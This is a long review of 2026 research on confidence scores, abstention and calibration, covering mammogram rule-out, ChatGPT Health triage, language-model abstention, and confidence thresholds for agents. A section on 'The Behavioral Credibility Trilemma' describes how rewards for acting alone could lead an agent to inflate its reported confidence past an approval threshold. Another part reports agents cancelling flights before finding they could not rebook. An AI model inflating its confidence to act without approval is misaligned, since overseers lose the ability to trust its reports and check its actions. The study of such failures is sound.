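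### Mammograms that no radiologist reads

A confident sepsis alert brings a patient extra attention, whereas a confident rule-out means that no radiologist reads the mammogram. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, so radiologists spend most of their screening time on normal images. A model could save much of that time by removing the mammograms it scores as very low risk, but no radiologist would see any cancers among them.

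In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) simulated such a system with 114,229 past mammograms from one institution in California. Mirai, an openly available model, scored each one for the risk of cancer within a year. In 864 cases, doctors had diagnosed cancer within 12 months of the mammogram. Radiologists had called the patient back for more tests in 716 of those cases and missed the cancer in the other 148.

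The simulated system ruled out every mammogram that scored at or below a cut-off, so a lower cut-off is stricter. Bernstein and colleagues measured the benefit by the caseload reduction rate, the share of mammograms that radiologists no longer have to read. They measured the harm in three ways:

- The gross false omission rate is the share of ruled-out mammograms that belong to patients with cancer.
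- The net false omission rate leaves out the cancers that radiologists had missed too, since ruling out those mammograms changes nothing.
- The adjusted net rate also subtracts any extra cancers that radiologists catch among the mammograms they still read.

Radiologists might catch more of those cancers because they have fewer images to read and know that the model has judged the remaining ones riskier. Nobody knows how many more they would catch, so the researchers tried several values between 10% and 70% of the cancers that radiologists currently miss. The table shows the two cut-offs they compared, 0.05 and 0.20, and a stricter one from their full results.

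| | Cut-off 0.02 | Cut-off 0.05 | Cut-off 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms ruled out | 11,287 (10%) | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 3 | 49 | 223 |
| Gross false omission rate | 0.03% | 0.12% | 0.26% |
| Cancers among them that radiologists had caught | 2 | 30 | 141 |
| Net false omission rate | 0.02% | 0.07% | 0.17% |
| Change in missed cancers with a 10% improvement | −13 | +17 | +134 |
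| Change in missed cancers with a 30% improvement | −42 | −9 | +121 |
| Unnecessary callbacks avoided | 593 | 2,444 | 5,803 |

The cut-off of 0.05 is the highest that causes no overall increase in missed cancers if radiologists improve by 30%. It rules out 30 cancers that radiologists would have caught and leaves them 129 that they previously missed. Catching 30% of those 129 would add about 39, enough to make up for the 30. Radiologists would need to improve by at least 23% to break even, and with no improvement the system would miss 30 more cancers than they do now.

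### What a missed cancer costs

Bernstein and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.20 because it maximizes Youden's J, a standard statistic that adds the share of cancers the model keeps for reading to the share of healthy mammograms it rules out, then subtracts 1. Maximizing J gives missing 1% of the cancers the same weight as reading 1% of the healthy mammograms.

The healthy mammograms outnumber the cancers by 131 to 1, so Youden's J gives one missed cancer the same weight as reading 131 healthy mammograms. If a radiologist needs three minutes for each, that is about six and a half hours of work. This ratio depends only on how common cancer is in the data. If cancer were half as common, a missed cancer would count as much as reading about 262 healthy mammograms, although it would be no worse for the patient.

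A hospital could instead compare the gains and losses from raising the cut-off. Going from 0.05 to 0.20 removes another 44,093 mammograms and another 111 cancers that radiologists had caught. That is 397 mammograms, or about 20 hours of reading at three minutes each, for each additional cancer. Below 0.05, the system removes about 1,370 mammograms, or almost 70 hours of reading, for each such cancer. The saved time could shorten waits for other patients. Moving to 0.20 also spares about 30 healthy people an unnecessary callback per additional cancer removed.

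Whether that is a good trade depends on the cancer, because a year's delay may matter little for a slow-growing tumor but a great deal for an aggressive one. The researchers count all cancers equally in their main figures. They also analyzed invasive cancers alone, but they didn't break the results down by age or breast density. Dense tissue can hide a tumor on a mammogram, so some cancers might score very low because they are hard to see.

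Stricter cut-offs reduce the net false omission rate in the table from 0.17% to 0.02%. But the average harm per missed cancer could rise if the few cancers with the lowest scores were unusually aggressive. Only three cancers scored below the strictest cut-off, so a study would need far more mammograms to test this.

Bernstein and colleagues present their numbers as an illustration and don't recommend a cut-off. They suggest that regulators could allow the highest cut-off that doesn't increase missed cancers overall, after a study in which radiologists read images with and without the rule-out system.

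### Emergency advice from ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing its advice on how urgently people should seek care, and they reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). The test shows how an overall accuracy figure can hide failures in the cases where mistakes do the most harm, though it isn't direct evidence about confidence thresholds because the service answered every time.

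The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs or laboratory results. They ran each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. For half of the vignettes, doctors had agreed on a single right answer.

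| Right advice | Responses | Correct | Correct with added findings | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35% | 66% | 5% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 97% | 89% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 86% | 68% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 44% | 53% |

ChatGPT Health was right in 66% of these 480 responses, but its advice wasn't urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It did worst on the least and most urgent cases, where its mistakes tended towards the middle of the scale. Mistakes on the most urgent cases are much more dangerous, because someone with a severe asthma attack may stay at home for another day, whereas someone with a sore throat may make an unnecessary appointment.

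The added findings increased overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, mainly because the service stopped sending so many healthy people to a doctor. Accuracy in emergencies fell by nine percentage points, although this drop could be due to chance. Someone who compared only the overall figures would conclude that the added findings made the service much safer.

The 52% figure is based on only four vignettes about two conditions, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). One of the paper's peer reviewers pointed this out in a review that Nature Medicine published. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In several of these, ChatGPT Health identified warning signs but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

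During the review, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four emergencies with classic symptoms: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health gave the right advice in all 128 responses. Combining these with the original emergencies lowers its failure rate from 52% to 17%. The reviewer also argued that 960 responses overstate the amount of testing, since most of the variations barely changed the advice. The results suggest a problem with emergencies that develop gradually, but two conditions are too few to estimate how often it occurs.

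Another reviewer doubted that the vignettes resembled real questions and thought people in an emergency would be more likely to call an ambulance. OpenAI similarly told the doctors' magazine Pulse that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the service, and added that the company continually updates the model. Ramaswamy and colleagues, who described their work as a stress test, replied to the reviewers that people with urgent symptoms can use the service at any hour.

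The researchers also asked ChatGPT Health for a confidence score. The score averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones, so a threshold would have done little to separate them. Among responses to the same vignette, confidence didn't significantly predict which were correct. The researchers don't report confidence by severity, so we can't tell whether scores were just as high when the service sent emergency patients home.

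The service also has a banner that directs people to a suicide and crisis line. In a further test of seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes, and it didn't reliably reach the people at greatest risk. It appeared in only 16 of 96 responses for three patients who had identified a method of suicide, but in 23 of 32 responses for one patient who hadn't. It rarely or never appeared for other patients without a method, so its appearance seems erratic rather than consistently more frequent for lower-risk patients.

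### How the answer format changes the result

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that much of the 52% figure comes from the design of the test. The original prompt made the model answer with one of four letters, told it to use only the information in the message, and ruled out clarifying questions. People using a chatbot normally describe the problem in ordinary language and can answer questions about it.

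In their first experiment, the researchers wrote an asthma case and gave it to five other models. When they had to choose a lettered option, three of the models each chose emergency care in at most 6 of 25 attempts, but they recommended it all 25 times when they could answer in their own words. The other two models were right every time in both formats.

They then ran the original study's 60 vignettes, without the variations in race, gender and circumstances, on six models. They did not retest ChatGPT Health itself because it wasn't available in Australia, where they work. Two of the six models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also sorted all the free-text answers into the four levels of urgency.

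| Format | Answers within the acceptable range | Emergencies with advice that wasn't urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient-style message, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient-style message, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |

This time, free-text answers did worse than letter answers. Every free-text failure recommended same-day care, which the scoring counted as "24–48 hours". Some patients following that advice would probably reach an emergency department and others might wait for an appointment, so it is hard to say how many of these answers were dangerous. In 60% of all free-text answers, the advice also depended on something the model asked the patient to check or report, which a single-message test can't follow up.

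Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate changes in the model's advice from changes in how the scoring treats it. According to the original study's data, ChatGPT Health itself had failed on one of the four emergency vignettes without variations. Neither that 25% nor the 52% failure rate across 64 closely related answers reliably estimates how often it fails in real use.

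Their results still strengthen the case for reporting errors by severity. Overall accuracy differed by less than six points between the three formats, but the failure rate in emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%.

### What clinicians do when a model withholds a prediction

Hospitals could have a model withhold its unreliable predictions and leave those decisions to clinicians. Simulations of this approach usually assume that clinicians then decide as well as they would if they had never used the model. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in an online survey of 259 clinicians.

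The clinicians read descriptions of real patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, a severe difficulty in breathing. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease could each be the cause, alone or in combination, and each has its own treatment. Each clinician first decided how to treat three patients without help. For the next six patients, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of a model's predictions and 134 to see only some of them. In place of each withheld prediction, the second group saw a message that the model "defers to you".

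The researchers used the correct answers, rather than the model's confidence, to choose which predictions to withhold. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions and showed the other 107. About 90% of the withheld predictions were wrong, and about 91% of those shown were right. This let them study how clinicians reacted separately from how well the predictions were selected. A real system would have to rely on something like a confidence score, so it would withhold more correct predictions and show more mistakes made with high confidence.

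The table covers only the decisions for which the model's prediction was unreliable.

| | No model | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatments back to their level without the model, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when the model gave them wrong advice. Their diagnoses followed a similar pattern, with more conditions missed. Jabbour and colleagues note that for acute respiratory failure, a missed treatment may be more harmful than an unnecessary one.

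Suppose that 50 of 100 patients have a condition, and that missing it does three times as much harm as treating someone who doesn't have it. At the rates in the table, the total harm is 66.5 units without the model, 89 with wrong predictions shown and 83.5 with predictions withheld. Withholding wrong predictions is better than showing them, but these patients would be better off if their clinicians had never used the model. A hospital would have to weigh that loss against the benefit of the accurate predictions it still shows.

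Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. After the three cases without the model, everyone in that group had to confirm that a withheld prediction could mean the condition was either present or absent, but this may not have been enough to prevent the mistake. The predictions still on screen may also have drawn attention to the other possible causes. Clinicians rated the cases as slightly harder when the model withheld predictions than when they worked alone.

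Missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice and 2 points among those who had. This suggests that training or experience with the tools could help, but the clinicians who had used them were also older and more likely to be physicians. The researchers treated the comparison as exploratory and didn't test whether the difference was statistically significant.

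The design leaves some doubt about the size of the effect. Every clinician worked without the model first, so tiredness or growing familiarity with the survey could have contributed to the later errors. Only the choice between showing and withholding predictions was randomized. Clinicians might also take more care with real patients than in a 20-minute survey.

The mammogram simulation depends on a similar assumption about people. Its cut-off of 0.05 adds no missed cancers only if radiologists become better at reading the images the model doesn't rule out. In Jabbour and colleagues' survey, clinicians did worse on the decisions the model left to them, but they saw a blank in place of a prediction, whereas the radiologists would be reading a riskier set of images. A hospital would need to test the rule-out system with its own staff before relying on either result.

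## Language models that answer or act when confident

ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was almost as high when its triage advice was wrong as when it was right. Other language models' confidence can be more informative, depending on the model, the subject and how researchers measure it. Errors also matter more when a model works as an agent, using software tools to book flights, send messages or delete files, because some of those actions can't be undone.

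### Three ways to obtain a confidence score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can calculate the model's confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. If the model gives B a probability of 0.45 and the other three letters 0.05 each, its confidence in B is 0.45 divided by the total of 0.60, or 75%. For a longer answer, researchers can average the probabilities of its tokens, but unusual wording may lower the score of a correct answer.

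Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain", or ask the same question ten times and count how many answers agree. Seven matching answers would give a confidence of 70%. A model that makes the same mistake all ten times would score 100%, and Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* that counting agreement can miss such consistent errors.

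### How confidence affects abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (March 2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether confidence influences a model's decision to answer. GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each and got 63.7% right. When they added a fifth option for abstaining, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its token-based confidence from the first round predicted these abstentions far better than question difficulty did. Accuracy on the questions it still answered was 69.1%, only 5.4 percentage points higher than on the full set.

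To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers altered the confidence of an open model, Gemma 3 27B. They measured how its internal activity differed between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while it responded to new ones. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they tried, and on 7.0% when they raised it.

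Gemma was right in 59.2% of its answers in the first case and 53.7% in the second. These figures imply that the additional answers it gave at high confidence were right about 51% of the time. Confidence strongly affected whether Gemma answered, but at the lower setting it withheld about as many right answers as wrong ones.

Kumaran and colleagues also told four models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a given percentage. The models abstained more as that percentage rose. The original wording had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers wrote 20 alternatives and used the one that worked best. They left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it had abstained on only 4% of questions in the earlier test. The results therefore apply to models that abstain, at least with suitable wording.

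### Models that ignored rising penalties

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (January 2026) told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer but left them to work out the confidence threshold for answering. Models earned 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and lost up to 100 points for a wrong answer. With b = 1 and c equal to the penalty, the threshold, c/(b + c), is 50% for a penalty of 1, about 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

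The models' stated confidence barely changed as the penalty rose, which is reasonable because a penalty doesn't affect the chance that an answer is right. But they also kept answering almost every question, even though the higher penalties should have made them abstain on many more. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made little difference.

Wang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if someone had applied the correct threshold to its stated confidence. The table shows scores for six of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The researchers divided each score by the penalty plus 1, so a mistake subtracts between 0.91 and 0.99 points.

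| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Score when the model decides | Score with the threshold imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 0.73 | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 0.58 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 0.48 | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 76% | 0.47 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next (thinking) | 94% | 0.82 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

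Imposing the threshold improved all ten models' scores by 0.31 to 0.69, but every model still scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. Qwen3-Next's stated confidence averaged 94%, but judging by its calibration error, only about one in eight of its answers was right. GPT-5 nano came closest to zero, presumably because its lower confidence made it abstain nearly every time.

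Confidence was more useful on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that were easier for the models. Imposing the threshold raised all ten models' average scores across all penalties, leaving nine of them above zero. GPT-5 nano's average rose from 0.16 to 0.26.

The models Kumaran and colleagues tested may have done better because the prompt gave them the threshold, whereas those Wang and colleagues tested had to derive it from the penalty. The two studies also used different questions and mostly different models. Six of the ten models in Wang and colleagues' study were smaller versions of their makers' models, so the strongest current models may respond differently. An organization can avoid the problem by calculating the threshold itself and withholding answers when the model's confidence is below it, but this works only if that confidence is accurate near the threshold.

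A separate model can also learn which answers to release. Terven and colleagues trained one to judge Qwen3-14B's answers and compared it with a filter based on Qwen's own recalibrated confidence. On trivia questions, the judge released answers to 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for the filter, and 14.5% of the released answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%. Per 1,000 questions, that is about 107 more answers with no more mistakes. On a second dataset, which the judge hadn't trained on, it beat the filter but still scored worse than never answering. Training Qwen itself to account for the penalty for mistakes didn't consistently improve results on either dataset.

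### When the most confident answers are worse

*Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* reports an April 2026 test of 20 models on 524 questions each. For each answer, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. Answers it both kept and bet on counted as the most confident. By this measure, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 85.3% overall but only 11.3% on its most confident tenth of answers.

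R1 kept only 18.1% of its answers. Of those, 25.3% were right, compared with 98.6% of the answers it withdrew. R1 therefore withdrew most of its right answers and kept most of its wrong ones, whereas uninformative confidence would have left both groups about equally accurate. If the scoring had treated "withdraw" as the confident choice, R1's scores would have ranked answers better than those of any other model in the test. This suggests that R1 may have misinterpreted the question, although the paper doesn't test this explanation.

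An organization that relied on these scores would have released R1's worst answers, whatever the cause. But the result doesn't show that R1's token probabilities or stated percentages are inverted too.

Most of the other models gave more useful scores. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 92.4% to 96.8% when only its most confident answers were counted, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy also rose. A threshold would have made no difference for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It kept 96.6% of its answers, and about 94% of both the kept and the withdrawn answers were correct.

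The test covered six kinds of task, and how well a model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones varied among them. Sonnet 4.6's confidence scores did this almost perfectly on executive-function tasks but no better than chance on tasks about planning its own future work. All 14 models that passed the overall check were close to chance or below it on at least one kind of task.

Confident mistakes also vary by subject. In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) asked GPT-4.1 mini 532 yes-or-no questions in 11 subjects. The model answered 21.1% of them wrongly with at least 80% confidence. When Okutomi told it to check its reasoning and let it abstain, that share fell to 6.4%, but the model answered only 57.1% of the questions. On a measure that counts each abstention as a moderate error, scores improved most in medical epidemiology and social statistics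 and got worse in technical standards, literature and entertainment. Each subject had only 35 to 64 questions, so the ranking of subjects is uncertain.

### Confidence in African languages

A model's confidence can also be much less reliable in one language than in another. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, November 2026) compared open models in English and 16 African languages. The main test used 500 professionally translated exam questions. Across seven models, accuracy in the African languages was half that in English. A right answer had a higher token-based confidence than a wrong one 60% of the time in the African languages, compared with 82% in English.

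Grimbly then measured what share of the African-language questions each model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, while keeping its error rate no higher than on all the English questions. The average share was 7.6%.

Low accuracy explains about half of the shortfall. Suppose a model is right on 80% of questions in English and 40% in an African language. If its confidence ranked the African-language answers perfectly, it could give the 40 right answers out of every 100 first and then 10 wrong ones before its error rate passed the English rate of 20%. It would cover 50% of the questions, close to the 50.8% that Grimbly calculates for the real models with perfect ranking. The drop from 50.8% to 7.6% comes from wrong answers that rank above right ones.

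Recalibration reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.43 to about 0.05, but it didn't change how the answers ranked by confidence. The most confident wrong answers still ranked above many right ones, so the share of questions the models could answer at the English error rate stayed at about 7.5%. Recalibration could still prevent harm, because a service with a fixed confidence threshold would withhold many mistakes that it previously gave to users.

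Even the 7.6% share, which is based on token probabilities, is optimistic, because Grimbly chose each threshold after seeing which answers were right. The confidence percentages that models stated were less well calibrated than token probabilities in the African languages, though about as well calibrated in English. When three models used agreement between repeated answers to measure confidence, none could answer any African-language questions at its English error rate.

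The cause of the gap is less clear. On the hardest tenth of the English questions, the models' confidence was even worse at ranking answers than in the African languages. When Grimbly compared questions that were equally difficult in English, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained. But the models were still less accurate in the African languages, so the questions may have been harder for them there. Machine-translating the questions into English closed about a quarter of the gap.

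The study measures mistakes on exam questions, not harm. Still, a health or legal service that tested its threshold only in English could expose speakers of these languages to confident mistakes much more often than it expected.

### Agents that act before they should stop

People can sometimes correct a wrong answer before they rely on it, but an agent may have cancelled a flight by the time anyone notices its mistake. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of simulated tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one version of the task. The other version has a single change, such as a conflicting instruction or a broken tool, so the agent should refuse or ask for clarification.

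An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs fully right, and one that acts at random gets at most 25% right. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% right, and 13 of the 17 models stayed below 50%. In some cases, the agent cancelled a customer's flight, found no suitable replacement and only then reported that the rebooking had failed. The benchmark measures what agents do, not how confident they are, and newer models may do better.

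Confidence is harder to define for an agent than for a single answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines it at each step as the probability that the whole task will eventually succeed, because several different steps may lead to success. A score of 95% doesn't measure how much damage the next step could do in the other 5% of cases. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent can be overconfident about whether to use a tool and underconfident about its final answer, or the reverse, so a single correction can't fix both.

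A model's stated confidence may be least useful when a failure is hard to notice. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), stated confidence performed poorly on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone apps where a failed attempt can look successful. It was higher for a successful attempt than for a failed one about 72% of the time. With scores based on the results of similar past tasks, this rose to 86%.

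### Requiring more confidence for severe actions

Several 2026 proposals would make an agent meet a higher threshold before it took a more harmful action. *Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) would let an agent act alone only if there was a high enough probability that it had understood the request, used acceptable evidence, followed a permitted method and stayed within its authority. The required probability would stay the same or rise with the action's severity. For example, an agent might reserve a fare by itself but need approval to buy the ticket. The paper presents a conceptual framework, with no experiment or suggested thresholds.

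Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, derive a specific rule for voice agents that can ask the user a question before acting. Let G be the gain from the right action, C the cost of a wrong one and k the effort of answering the question. The usual formula gives acting an expected value of p × G − (1 − p) × C. If a question always settles the matter, asking is worth G − k. Acting is therefore at least as good as asking when

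p ≥ 1 − k/(G + C).

If the right action gains 10 and a question costs 1, the thresholds are as follows.

| Cost of a wrong action | Threshold if the alternative is doing nothing | Threshold if the agent can ask |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 95% |
| 90 | 90% | 99% |
| 990 | 99% | 99.9% |

The thresholds in the last column are higher because asking usually leads to the right action, while doing nothing has no benefit. As with account bans, overconfidence does more damage when the stakes are higher.

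Latif and colleagues also tested a system that weighs the risk of an action along with evidence about who is speaking to whom. On recorded audio, it reduced the share of other people's conversation that the agent treated as commands from 41% to 7–10%. The agent still served 83% to 85% of valid requests, provided its clarifying questions worked. The evidence about who was speaking to whom mattered most, so this result doesn't show how much the higher thresholds for risky actions contributed.

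*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) applies a similar idea to information an agent stored from earlier tasks. Its method estimates the chance that a stored fact is wrong, then weighs possible consequences such as contacting the wrong person or breaking a policy. The model's stated confidence is only one input to that estimate, because models can be confidently wrong.

All these rules assume that a 99% confidence score is as reliable for deleting a file as for drafting an email. None of this work appears to test agents' calibration separately for reversible and irreversible actions. *UndoBench* (2026) groups its results by how reversible the actions are, but measures how well agents recover from problems. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) measures calibration, but compares tasks that an agent can complete with tasks where something blocks it.

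### How rewards for autonomy can inflate confidence

A confidence threshold can make an agent's confidence scores less accurate if training rewards the agent for acting without approval. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* for an agent that reports its confidence and may act alone only if the report passes a threshold. Training penalizes the agent for the squared error in its reported confidence and rewards it for acting.

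Suppose an action has a 60% chance of success and the threshold for acting is 90%. An honest report of 60% incurs no penalty but doesn't let the agent act. A report of 90% incurs a penalty of (0.9 − 0.6)², or 0.09. If acting adds 0.2 to the reward, the inflated report gets a higher total, so training would favor it. For the same reason, the agent would report 90% for every action with a chance of success between about 45% and 90%.

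Raising the threshold to 99% would stop the agent from acting when its chance of success was below about 54%, but the agent would report 99% confidence whenever its actual chance was between about 54% and 99%. If severe actions also earned a larger reward, the agent would pass the threshold with even lower chances of success. A threshold that rises with severity could therefore still let risky actions through if the agent benefits from passing it.

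Lovén and colleagues tested the formula by generating up to 32 answers to each of 100 questions with a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and using the reward to select one. They did not train an agent or have one take actions. With the largest reward for passing the threshold, the average squared error of the selected answers' confidence was 41% higher than with no such reward. With a threshold of 70%, 65.8% of the answers selected for hard questions had scores between 70% and 80%, compared with 18.6% without selection.

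Two other small models gave similar results. Because the researchers built the reward into the selection rule, the experiment shows that selecting for approval can distort confidence, but not that deployed agents have learned to inflate their confidence. One solution they propose is to have a separate part of the system judge confidence, one that gains nothing when the agent acts.

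## Measuring calibration where mistakes cost most

A developer has to compare confidence with accuracy separately for each action to find out whether an agent's 99% confidence is as reliable for deleting a file as for drafting an email. The usual measure of calibration pools all predictions. Newer measures assess calibration within groups, but researchers usually define the groups by traits such as age or sex, not by how much harm a mistake would do.

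### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If s is the confidence score and Acc(s) is the share of predictions with that score that are right, then

ECE = E|Acc(s) − s|.

Analysts estimate expected calibration error (ECE) by grouping predictions with similar confidence scores into bins. If 600 predictions average 70% confidence and 65% accuracy, and 400 average 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, the estimated ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 percentage points.

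The estimate of expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how predictions are binned. Overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out, which makes the estimate too low. Chance differences between confidence and accuracy make it too high, because ECE counts a gap in either direction as an error. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the usual estimate tends to be too high.

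ECE can also jump after a tiny change in the scores. Gopalan and Hu describe a model that gives each of two cases a 50% chance of an event, which happens in only one of them. Its ECE is 0. If the model had given 49.9% to the case without the event and 50.1% to the other, its ECE would be 0.499, because each score would apply to only one case, and the event's frequency at that score would be either 0% or 100%.

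Berta and colleagues avoid bins by training a second model to correct the scores and measuring how much the correction helps on data it wasn't trained on. If the correction is imperfect, the result can understate the true error, but on average it won't exceed it. The method can also separate overconfidence, which lets through actions that should have been stopped, from underconfidence, which holds back actions that should have gone ahead. That distinction helps in setting thresholds.

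### Calibration by age, income or amount

Even a perfect estimate of ECE can't detect differences between cases with the same score. Kelly and Smyth (2023), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, proposed comparing confidence with accuracy at each value of some other variable v, such as a patient's age:

VCE(v) = |Acc(v) − E[s | v]|.

Here Acc(v) is the model's accuracy on cases with that value, and E[s | v] is its average confidence on them. The average of VCE over all cases is the variable-based expected calibration error, or VECE.

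Kelly and Smyth trained a neural network to predict heart disease and recalibrated it with a standard method. On 15,000 test patients, its expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.74%, and its reliability diagram lay almost on the diagonal. Its variable-based ECE (VECE) for age, which measures calibration error across ages, was 2.04%. The model was underconfident by five percentage points or more for some younger patients and clearly overconfident for older ones. If wrong predictions harm older patients more, the model was overconfident where mistakes do the most harm.

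The differences were larger for a model that used census records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. After recalibration, its VECE was 9.95% for years of education, 9.59% for age and 7.94% for weekly working hours. At the worst age, confidence and accuracy differed by about 23 points. Kelly and Smyth suggest ranking variables by VECE to decide which to investigate. A bank could include payment amount, and a hospital could include severity.

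They also tested using a decision tree to divide the cases by the variable, for instance into age ranges, and then recalibrating the scores within each range with a standard method. This can reduce both ECE and VECE.

Kelly and Smyth prove that either measure can be zero while the other is large. With two possible answers, the larger one can be 0.25, and the figure approaches 0.5 as the number of possible answers grows. Two simple models illustrate the proofs:

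- A model gives every patient 75% confidence. It is right about all the younger half and 50% of the older half. Its ECE is 0, but its VECE for age is 0.25.
- A model gives half of each age group 50% confidence and the other half 100%, and is right 75% of the time in all four cases. Its VECE for age is 0, but its ECE is 0.25.

The two measures are equal when a model is overconfident at every score and every value of the variable, or underconfident at all of them. Before recalibration, the census model's ECE and its VECE for age were both 20.67%. Recalibration usually removes the consistent part of the error, so the measures are most likely to differ in recalibrated models.

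### Checking the score and the cost feature together

An organization that calculated both measures could still miss the problem. In this invented example, each cell contains 100 predictions.

| | 60% confidence | 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 50 right | 100 right |
| Costly cases | 70 right | 80 right |

The model is right 60% of the time at 60% confidence and 90% of the time at 90%, so its ECE is 0. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75% in each kind of case, so its VECE is 0 too. But if the system acts only at 90% confidence, it makes 20 mistakes in the cases where mistakes do the most harm, twice as many as we would expect at that confidence.

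A test therefore has to check calibration separately for each value of the cost feature, which in the example means checking all four cells. The cells above the threshold are enough to judge the actions, but the other cells show what would happen if the organization lowered its threshold.

### Multicalibration

*Multicalibration* (Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) extended this kind of check to many groups at once. Multicalibration requires the scores to be calibrated within each group in a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, as with women, older patients and people with diabetes.

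Their algorithm starts with an existing model and repeats these steps:

1. Sort the cases by group and score, for example older patients with scores near 90%.
2. Find a category whose average score differs from the actual frequency by more than a set tolerance.
3. Shift the scores in that category by the difference.
4. Check all the categories again, and stop when none exceeds the tolerance.

The corrections have to be repeated because the groups overlap. Lowering the scores of older patients also lowers those of older women, which could leave the model underconfident for women overall. Each correction reduces the model's average squared error, which can't fall below zero, so the process eventually ends.

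In the worked example of 200 actions with 95% confidence, the algorithm would raise the scores of the 120 ordinary cases to 97.5% and lower those of the 80 high-stakes cases to 91.25%. The high-stakes cases would then fall below 93%, the minimum confidence at which acting on them is worthwhile. A correction based only on the score would change nothing, because 95% already matched the average accuracy across all 200 actions. Rabanser and Papernot likewise found that a correction must use features of a case besides its score to meaningfully improve how a model ranks its predictions.

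Multicalibration algorithms don't always help in practice. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, ran them more than 45,000 times on tables, text and images. Models that were well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too. For simple neural networks trained on tables, the algorithms did not improve calibration in the worst group. They helped more with large image and language models, but needed careful tuning and a lot of data. Simpler recalibration methods sometimes did almost as well.

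These results are partly reassuring, but Hansen and colleagues chose groups that matter for fairness, and groups defined by how much harm a mistake would do might give different results. They also measured each group's calibration error over all its scores, and a group with low overall error can still be badly calibrated among the few cases that pass a strict threshold.

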